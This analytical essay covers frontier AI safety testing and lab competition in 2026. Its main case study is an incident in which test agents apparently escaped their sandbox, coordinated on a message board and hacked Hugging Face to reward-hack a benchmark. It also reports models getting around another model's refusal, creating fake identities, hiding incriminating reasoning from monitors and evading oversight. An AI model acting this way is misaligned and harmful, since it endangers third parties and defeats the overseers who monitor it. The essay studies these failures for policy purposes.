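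The level is still in the April 2026 version, though Google DeepMind calls it exploratory and says it may change substantially. The company recommends the same security for a highly manipulative model as for one that could greatly assist cyber attacks. It argues against more expensive protection partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society may be able to defend itself.

In May 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back into its policies, but only in the document it wrote to comply with the law. The EU's Code of Practice, which translates the AI Act into commitments for developers, names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's document covers the same four, so regulation is the most likely reason for the change. OpenAI still has no tiers for manipulation, and says that monitoring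 after release may work better than testing beforehand.

### Persuasion can be measured

Google DeepMind has shown one way to test AI models for manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers recorded people's attitudes and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group got no AI, while the other two talked to a model that was steering them towards a view, with explicit instructions to manipulate in only one of those groups. They then measured attitudes again and looked at behaviour, such as what people did in a simulated investment task or which dietary supplements they preferred.

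The models were least effective at manipulating people about health. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so a lab can't test manipulation on investments and assume the result holds for elections. The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the conversations and found them most often when the models had instructions to use them. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind released the materials, so other labs can run the same kind of study.

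How persuasive a model seems could also depend on the kind of influence a lab tests. Suppose one openly persuasive conversation moves opinion by 20 points on a 100-point scale, while weeks of covert hints move it by 1 point. A lab would think its model highly persuasive if it tested only open conversations, and unpersuasive if it tested only covert influence.

If slow influence has such small effects, it is expensive to test. In a simple trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is about

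n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)²

where d is the effect the researchers want to detect and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions vary. The other numbers give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 20-point effect needs about 25 people in each group, while the 1-point effect needs about 9,800. Recording each person's opinion beforehand reduces both numbers, but the small effect still needs 400 times as many people. An exploit benchmark needs no participants at all.

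A small effect can still matter if enough people experience it. A one-point shift could decide a close referendum, so a pass mark based on the effect per person would have to account for how many people use the model.

### Why slow harms resist a pass mark

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- There is a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm.
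- Tests can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
- The harm would be severe.
- Nobody could already cause it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost without frontier AI.
- It would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Cyber attacks on critical systems meet all five conditions. Gradual dependence on chatbots would probably fail the last one even if researchers could measure it perfectly, so better tests alone would not get it onto the list.

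OpenAI's legal document sets a lower threshold for severity, but its example is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that led 100 million people to waste $20 each would cause $2 billion in damage without any single incident of that size.

Slow harms are also hard to test because they depend on more than the model. A lab can check whether an exploit works on a given system, but whether AI puts people out of work depends on what employers do with it, how cheap it is and which new jobs appear. Whether it concentrates power depends on who owns the best models and what governments let them do. A lab can't observe any of this by testing one model before release. Even after release, researchers would struggle to find a similar economy without AI for comparison, or to tell how much of the change came from one company's model.

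Someone also has to choose the pass mark, which is harder for economic risks than for security risks. Almost everyone agrees that strangers should not be able to break into a hospital's computers, but people disagree about how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for cheaper services, and some workers want AI to take over parts of their jobs. A lab has no special authority to decide this. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for cybersecurity, biological threats and risks from agents, such as attempts to get around safeguards. He left economic questions to society as a whole, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. That division is reasonable only if someone outside the labs takes on the economic questions.

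Researchers can still measure such harms by tracking users, wages or market shares over time. The results would come too late to inform the decision to release a particular model, but they could inform rules for later models.

### What public benchmarks cover

The EU's Code also has a more detailed list of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies for developers to consider. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how many benchmark questions related to items on this list. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks, after comparing its labels with human experts' labels on a sample of 597. Agreement was good, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. A question could count towards more than one item.

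| Item on the EU list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
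| Automated AI research | 0 |

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions related to hallucination, and 96.4% of all bias questions came from a single benchmark, BBQ. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the questions into the Code's four systemic risks, harmful manipulation appeared to have 88.2% coverage, against 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because it comes almost entirely from questions about hallucination and bias. The 642 questions on manipulation itself are only 0.3% of the total.

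Some of the labels also look wrong. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully. It labelled the same number as tests of hallucination and 1,855 as tests of unreliable performance. The exam consists of expert academic questions, so Gemini probably gave most of them the same three labels regardless of their content. Prandi and colleagues treat the exam as the only meaningful test of harmful tendencies in their collection, which seems too generous.

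The count shows that general benchmarks provide very little information about severe risks, but it doesn't show that labs failed to test for them. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, and none of the six was a dedicated security test or a lab's private evaluation. The cyber figure also no longer reflects what is available, because ExploitGym alone has 898 tasks.

Labs' public documents show a similar preference for general tests. Prandi and colleagues found that all five large developers they studied used MMLU, an exam of academic knowledge. Only two used each of BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (whether models repeat common falsehoods) and SecureBio (biosecurity).

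The 2025 launch announcements that Baack and colleagues studied included no safety benchmarks, not even one for resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Labs evidently had safety tests available. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023, and another 15 datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024. Labs left the results to their technical documents, presumably because they did not think safety scores would help sell a model.

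Many benchmarks also lack a clear definition of what they measure. In a review of 445 language-model benchmarks cited by Branford and Kraft, more than half relied on a contested definition or had none. Almost half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. This is a bigger problem for benchmarks of "toxicity" or "fairness" than for tests of exploits, where the tester can see whether the program ran.

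### When a safety score mostly measures ability

In 2024 Ren and colleagues gave the name "safetywashing" to presenting general improvements in ability as progress on safety. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability. A truthfulness test, for example, may reward correct answers. A larger model can answer more questions correctly, so its score improves even if it is just as likely as before to make up an answer when it lacks the right one.

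If a safety score has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability across many models, differences in ability account for 64% of the variation in the score (0.8 squared), leaving at most 36% for differences in how safely the models behave. It would be fairer to compare models of about equal ability, or to check whether a lab's safety training raised the score without making the model more capable.

The count by Prandi and colleagues has the same problem. About 85% of its questions on hallucination come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination. They acknowledge that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up.

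Ren and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to every safety test. The GPT-6.2 models were more capable than their predecessors but more often hid the fact that something had stopped them from doing their work. If results on a safety test can worsen while ability improves, a buyer can learn something from them that the ability score doesn't show. Tests of dangerous skills are a different case because they are supposed to track ability. A lab can't present a higher exploit score as evidence of a safer model, although it can advertise the score as an achievement.

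### Did the tests follow the worry?

There is a good case that cyber risk gets attention because it deserves it. OpenAI was tracking cyber attacks in April 2025, 13 months before ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared. In August 2025, Prandi and colleagues found only 31 questions on offensive cyber across six popular benchmarks. Dedicated tests such as Cybench existed, but the best-known benchmarks had too few cyber questions to explain why labs chose to track this risk.

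The danger of cyberattacks then became real. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites early evidence about Astra and an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as reasons for OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring and containment more urgently. A cyberattack can do enormous damage in a day, and a lab can reduce the risk by restricting its own product. A sensible lab would therefore put cyber risk near the top of its list even if nobody published exploit scores.

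Other entries on the list support this explanation. Labs track the risk of biological weapons even though the tests are indirect and a high score is useless for advertising. They also track automated AI research, even though some of the best evidence comes from inside the company and has no scoring rule.

But measurability matters too, since OpenAI made it a condition for tracking a risk. Despite the severity of nuclear weapons, OpenAI moved them from its tracked dangers to its research categories in 2025, partly because nobody can study the risk fully without classified information. It also cited the difficulty of getting fissile material. Google DeepMind kept nuclear weapons in its critical level, which shows that a lab can set a threshold for a danger it can't fully test.

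Manipulation is harder to classify. The harm is real, since OpenAI investigates influence operations that use its products, and researchers have shown how to measure it. Google DeepMind released its test materials two months before OpenAI published its document without tiers, so the lack of a method was probably not the main obstacle. OpenAI's explanation, that the harm differs in kind and needs other remedies, fits better. However, two months is a short time to adopt a new method, and studies with thousands of people take far longer than an automated test.

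The evidence so far suggests that labs listed most dangers out of concern about sudden, severe harm, and that ease of measurement influenced which of them got detailed thresholds and frequent public scores. Labs could settle much of the argument by publishing what they spend on testing each danger. If ease of measurement drives their choices, spending should rise when a cheap automated test appears, even if experts' estimates of the danger have not changed. Spending should instead rise after an incident or a new estimate of the harm if concern is the main driver, even when the only available tests are slow and expensive. OpenAI's next decision on manipulation would also suggest concern if it adds tiers after a serious influence campaign, or ease of measurement if it adds them once an automated test can replace human participants.

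## What does the race do to safety testing?

In late July 2026, several people who test frontier models for dangerous abilities complained to Axios that they were running out of time (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They said labs sometimes gave them days with a new model before release, when they used to get weeks. Testers often share one capped connection to the model, so they may hit the cap before finishing a large evaluation.

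Axios did not say which labs or how many testers this applied to, so it's hard to know how common such short testing periods are. But OpenAI's release schedule makes the complaint plausible. Between GPT-5.6 in late June and GPT-6.2 in mid-November, the company announced seven models or families of models, about 24 days apart on average. A team that needs four weeks per model would still be testing one when the next arrived, even if it tested only OpenAI's models.

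Harder tests also cost more. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers) can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws alone for a test the size of ExploitBench, which has 41, would cost about $2 million to $4 million. One frontier lab dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

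Money is not the only constraint. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blames most of these problems on labs giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to avoid upsetting them. Voluntary access does not explain the price of a zero-day, but he is probably right about time and usage caps, because a lab can change both whenever it wants. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI gave outside investigators unusually high usage limits and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

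### What labs may do when a rival is less careful

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

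The clause relies on marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. If attackers can use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request. This reasoning makes sense for any one lab, but it gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards. Open-weight models are the hardest case. Those with Astra's cyber skills may arrive in 2027, and OpenAI could then argue that the clause applies. Its safeguards would depend mainly on its judgement about overall risk.

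OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause so far. When it released Astra in September, it added safeguards.

Anthropic made a broader change in February with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every lab should have to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. One safeguard against misuse of the marginal-risk argument is that Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to describe the full danger from a model, including danger that rivals' models already pose.

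The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei also argued that a responsible lab influences the industry much more when it is at the frontier. But he accepted that Anthropic could have handled some things on Calvin's list of criticisms better, including a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

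Amodei's argument about influence could justify almost any release that keeps Anthropic ahead. An unconditional promise to stop would have ruled out some releases, if Anthropic had kept it when a rival was about to overtake the company.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. Some of the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. An internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, though Sol also took part. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

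Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a primary driver of the incident, along with the agents' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they spent more effort on reasoning, and OpenAI had let some of them reason far more than its products allow.

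Most of the agents had already cheated to get the secret string that counted as the answer. But some had read ExploitGym's paper and code online and learned that the official grader also checks whether a model exploited the intended flaw. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to try to satisfy that check. OpenAI's own grader did not include that check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

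OpenAI may have used the same grader for the ExploitGym scores it publishes. If so, those scores are closer to the share of secrets fetched than to the official measure. That would help explain why the score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 in June, 25.95%, was almost double the official score from May but close to the 23.4% of tasks in which the model had fetched the secret. This evidence is only suggestive, and OpenAI may have graded the September tests differently, since it used a revised version of the benchmark.

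Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left the board. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then carried on when a different agent told it to go ahead.

### The warnings that came first

OpenAI discovered the break-in on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly, and took another day to connect its own agents to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI says that staff traced a security alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service.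 OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI was already using a monitoring system to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later found that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

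OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They focused on how the agents behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the May sighting, the June alert and the first repairs, which would best show whether staff were under pressure to keep testing. The public account of those events comes from OpenAI.

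### What OpenAI found in training, and what it changed

The agents had learned some of this behaviour in earlier training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the task's set-up, copied the original and earned a high reward, so the training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during training that contributed to the research model.

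Some training tasks were impossible by accident. In one, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it had no permitted way to open. Training that rewards only completed tasks would favour an agent that found a forbidden way to open them. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks, but its training runs are too large for it to catch them all. It also points out that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, so it is difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones.

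After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, according to a July update from OpenAI (2026). It also strengthened the isolation of its test environments. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that look at how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is broken.

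The new graders address the cause most directly, but they could lower OpenAI's benchmark scores. ExploitGym gives no credit for correctly concluding that a flaw can't be exploited, and Claude Opus 4.7 probably lost points by stopping early. A model that learns to stop safely will sometimes stop on a task it could have solved, and a rival model that keeps trying will score higher.

### The follow-up test

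OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would do something similar. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second secret in the surrounding test system, outside the assigned target. Reaching the second secret took effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. A well-behaved model should leave it alone no matter how often it fails at the assigned problem.

The September launch post for Astra from OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In Astra's system card, however, OpenAI gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. The launch post says its scores are the maximum at any effort level, which doesn't explain why its figure is the lower one. Both figures come from tests without production safeguards, and the difference from Astra is enormous either way. The system card also has results from related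 tests:

| Behaviour, without production safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted secret | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around another model's refusal to approve an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to imitate the planted-secret test, which makes the result more convincing, though its training does penalise cheating in general. But OpenAI designed that test around a failure that Sol had already shown, and it repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke misbehaviour. A new model will tend to look good on tests that its developer built from an old model's mistakes, even if it has different weaknesses.

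Astra does seem to have some, since it still looked for ways around about a fifth of the barriers. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for omitting independent tests, described in the system card, in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on open-source software maintainers. Socket sells security software, so it benefits from the alarm, but the omission matters to anyone who saw only the 0%. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in the written reasoning that monitors read.

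OpenAI has reported a rate of under 1% for GPT-6 Cyber as well, but it's unclear whether the settings match. In another evaluation of whether models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The same reduction would bring Sol's 55.4% below 1%, so different settings alone could explain the gap between the two models.

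The planted-secret test is now part of the competition it was meant to make safer. OpenAI put the result near the top of its launch post, where a score of zero helps sell the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that models may recognise a test and behave differently. It reports that models with better scores on one of its tests tended to behave better in real use. This suggests such tests are useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that a model with a perfect score is safe.

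### METR's review of Anthropic

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse.

METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. METR was also not confident that the methods behind the report would reveal a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was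 weaker than a reader of that version would have thought.

A model's limited ability is a poor long-term safeguard when the company is working to make the model more capable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If limited ability would have kept the risk low for another year at the old pace, it would do so for six months at the new pace, or between four and nine months across METR's range. Nobody knows how much time there is, but the Hugging Face incident shows how a model can behave once it is skilled enough to break out and the safeguards are missing.

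Careful reviews also take a long time compared with the gap between releases. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* gives the Risk Report's cut-off date as 15 July. METR's review came out 97 days later, after Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. METR did test Opus 5.5 separately before its release.

In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues that periodically assessing a whole company is a more promising way to address misalignment than checking one model at release. The Hugging Face incident supports this view. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that caused most of the damage, so even a long testing period before release would not have covered it.

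### Competition or rapid progress?

Rapid progress would probably have caused some of these failures without any competition. Reward hacking is at least a decade old, and a lab with no rivals would still want to train models against automatic checks. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency.

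The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem. In a test that began on 25 July, it told agents which systems were off limits and gave them live internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another lab. So an organisation with no product to launch can also underestimate what agents will do, although the agents it tested came from labs that do compete.

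Competition better explains the weak precautions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and blames a "move fast and break things" attitude at AI companies. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said the companies were not being nearly careful enough. He wants a change of culture as well as new rules.

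But a company can be careless without competition. OpenAI's monitors might have been off during the tests because of their cost, because staff were in a hurry or because nobody thought to turn them on. The company's account doesn't establish which. Records of how staff weighed the June alert against their testing schedule would be much better evidence than anything published so far. Most likely, progress created the danger and competition left less time to deal with it, but the claim about competition is an inference.

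Labs have accepted some delays despite the competition. Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He thinks the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. OpenAI says it first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

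Anthropic could wait partly because it was ahead. Waiting was harder for OpenAI, which was slightly behind. In OpenAI's own September launch table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63.1. Anthropic had released Opus 5 three days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. A lab that is slightly behind can therefore still stop training for a while, at least after a public failure. OpenAI launched Astra eight days after it published its report on the incident.

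## What could point the competition elsewhere?

Reformers can try to change what evaluators score, who sees the scores, or how much pressure labs face to move fast. Changing what gets scored is easiest, because anyone can publish a benchmark. Reducing the pressure requires government action or an agreement between rival labs.

### Scoring repair

In Raman and colleagues' contest theory, labs invest more in a capability when evaluators give it more weight, so a prominent benchmark for fixing software should lead them to work more on repair. DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed how to score repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws, most of them planted by the organisers, in real open-source software without human help.

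In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a patch earned 3 to 6 points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned only 1 to 2, according to *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). Teams earned more for faster submissions and lost points for inaccurate ones. In the August 2025 final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). They patched 68% of the planted flaws, up from 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. By March 2026 the finalists had also found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux, and earned another $830,000 in prizes, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

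The main weakness is that a program can't reliably tell a good patch from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler repair agents the same flaws and proof of each one. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The table shows how many of the 63 flaws each agent patched acceptably.

| Agent | Passed automatic checks | Also passed human review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 |
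| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 |

MultiRetrieval came first on the automatic checks, but the human reviewers ranked Claude Code first. Both gaps are small, though a leaderboard based on either measure would still have shown a winner. Some of the patches the reviewers rejected stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by capping how many times an endless loop could run. A lab that trained a model against the automatic checks would reward patches like these.

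Testing each patch against more attacks helps, and the organisers tested patches against every attack that any team had found. But a good repair benchmark then needs many attacks, so labs would still have to work on offence even if they were scored on repair.

The contest also provides little evidence about whether labs would compete on a repair score, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits and support but did not take part. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept running after close rivals' systems had stopped. Staying running is useful, but it doesn't measure how well a model repairs software. Endor Labs' test comes closer to measuring that, and labs could report the results in their launch tables if customers asked for them.

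### Ranking conduct

Evaluators can also score how models behave. At the start of December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public ranking based on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results:

| Test | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated on a task | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
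| Obeyed hidden malicious instructions within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

Google has the best model on one test and the worst on the other, so it can truthfully advertise a first place. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and open-weight models were among those that cheated most. Part of this gap may reflect capability, since a model that can do the task has less need to cheat. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when capability gains are presented as safety progress.

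Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". It is too early to know whether it will. OpenAI put Astra's 0% on the planted-secret test near the top of its September launch post, which suggests labs will advertise good conduct when they have it. Better evidence of such a race would be lower cheating rates in Google's and xAI's next models, on other evaluators' tests as well as Gray Swan's.

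Labs could game this ranking too. Gray Swan measured cheating in only 25 scenarios, and a lab could train on similar ones. Models might also learn to hide their cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute looks for cheating with an automated monitor that reads each model's reasoning and actions. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases, and it warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. With a monitor like this, and ignoring false alarms,

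measured cheating = actual cheating × share detected

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches 80% of those runs. The published cheating rate is 8%. If the next model cheats just as often but the monitor catches only 40% of those runs, the published rate falls to 4% and the new model appears to cheat half as often.

Gray Swan also has business ties to the companies it ranks. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*). Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. Two of its customers scored very poorly, which supports that claim, but OpenAI's first place would be more convincing if someone without those ties reproduced it.

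### Making scores harder to chase

Evaluators can keep testing the same subjects but make it harder for models to score well without the relevant skills. Wohnig and colleagues want benchmarks to work like supervised exams. The questions would stay secret until the test, and every model would run in the same sealed environment. After each round, the organisers would replace a fixed share of the questions. They would also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each question in advance, so they could later prove they had not changed it. Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype, PeerBench, which they see as an addition to open benchmarks.

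Fresh questions can change a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench and 39% on OpenAI's private version, although the private test was also harder in other ways.

Even when a test is kept secret, an agent can look for the answers while taking it. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed old transcripts and found agents solving tasks with information they were not supposed to have. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also looking for answers. So a hidden test also needs an isolated computer system and someone to review what the agents did.

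Replacing a quarter of an exploit test the size of ExploitBench would take about ten new flaws per round. At the prices EquiStamp's chief executive gave for unpublished flaws, each round would cost $500,000 to $1 million.

Whoever runs a private test has a lot of power and can skew the results without meaning to. Wohnig and colleagues say that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam picked five models and kept only the questions that all five failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any other model. Public oversight could help. In *Benchmarks Matter*, the ARC Prize Foundation asks the US government to set up a benchmarking office that would work with independent test-makers. The foundation is one of those test-makers, so it would probably benefit.

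Disclosing how many variants a lab tried would take much less work. If a lab tried 27 equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 10 points, a reader who knows the number can subtract about 20 points from the best score to account for luck. The leaderboard's operator could publish the number, so readers wouldn't have to rely on the labs' honesty. Disclosure would not correct for variants that a lab has designed to please voters.

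### Reporting dangerous scores only to governments

Labs could report their exploit scores to government institutes instead of publishing them. Launch tables would then no longer compare rivals' exploit scores, so a lab that held back on improving its models' ability to write exploits would not publicly fall behind.

The US government already keeps some of its testing secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an article for the policy research group Federation of American Scientists, objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, should check the tests.

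The civilian testing centre, CAISI, is poorly equipped to receive secret scores. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics could alter its findings, while others think the connection could bring it more money.

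Outsiders would lose a lot if scores were kept secret. Published scores let researchers notice that GPT-5.5's ExploitGym result had almost doubled even though the model's name hadn't changed. They also help defenders judge how quickly they need to patch. Secrecy would do little directly to hinder attackers, because a score doesn't contain instructions for breaking into anything.

The benefit would have to come from weaker competition, which is also uncertain. Labs could still show the scores privately to security customers, who are the most likely to pay for the ability. A government label might even become an advertisement if a lab could boast that its model was powerful enough to need special handling.

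A milder option looks better. Labs could keep publishing exploit scores in their safety reports but leave them out of launch announcements and comparisons with rivals. Researchers would lose almost no information. But the first lab to advertise its scores again would get the headlines, so keeping labs to this would take an agreement or a rule.

### Rules for every lab

A rule that binds every lab reduces competitive pressure directly, because a careful lab no longer falls behind its rivals by obeying it. The US has mostly tried voluntary rules.

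Trump's June order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing frontier models. Developers could submit a model and, if it met a classified threshold, would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly said 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

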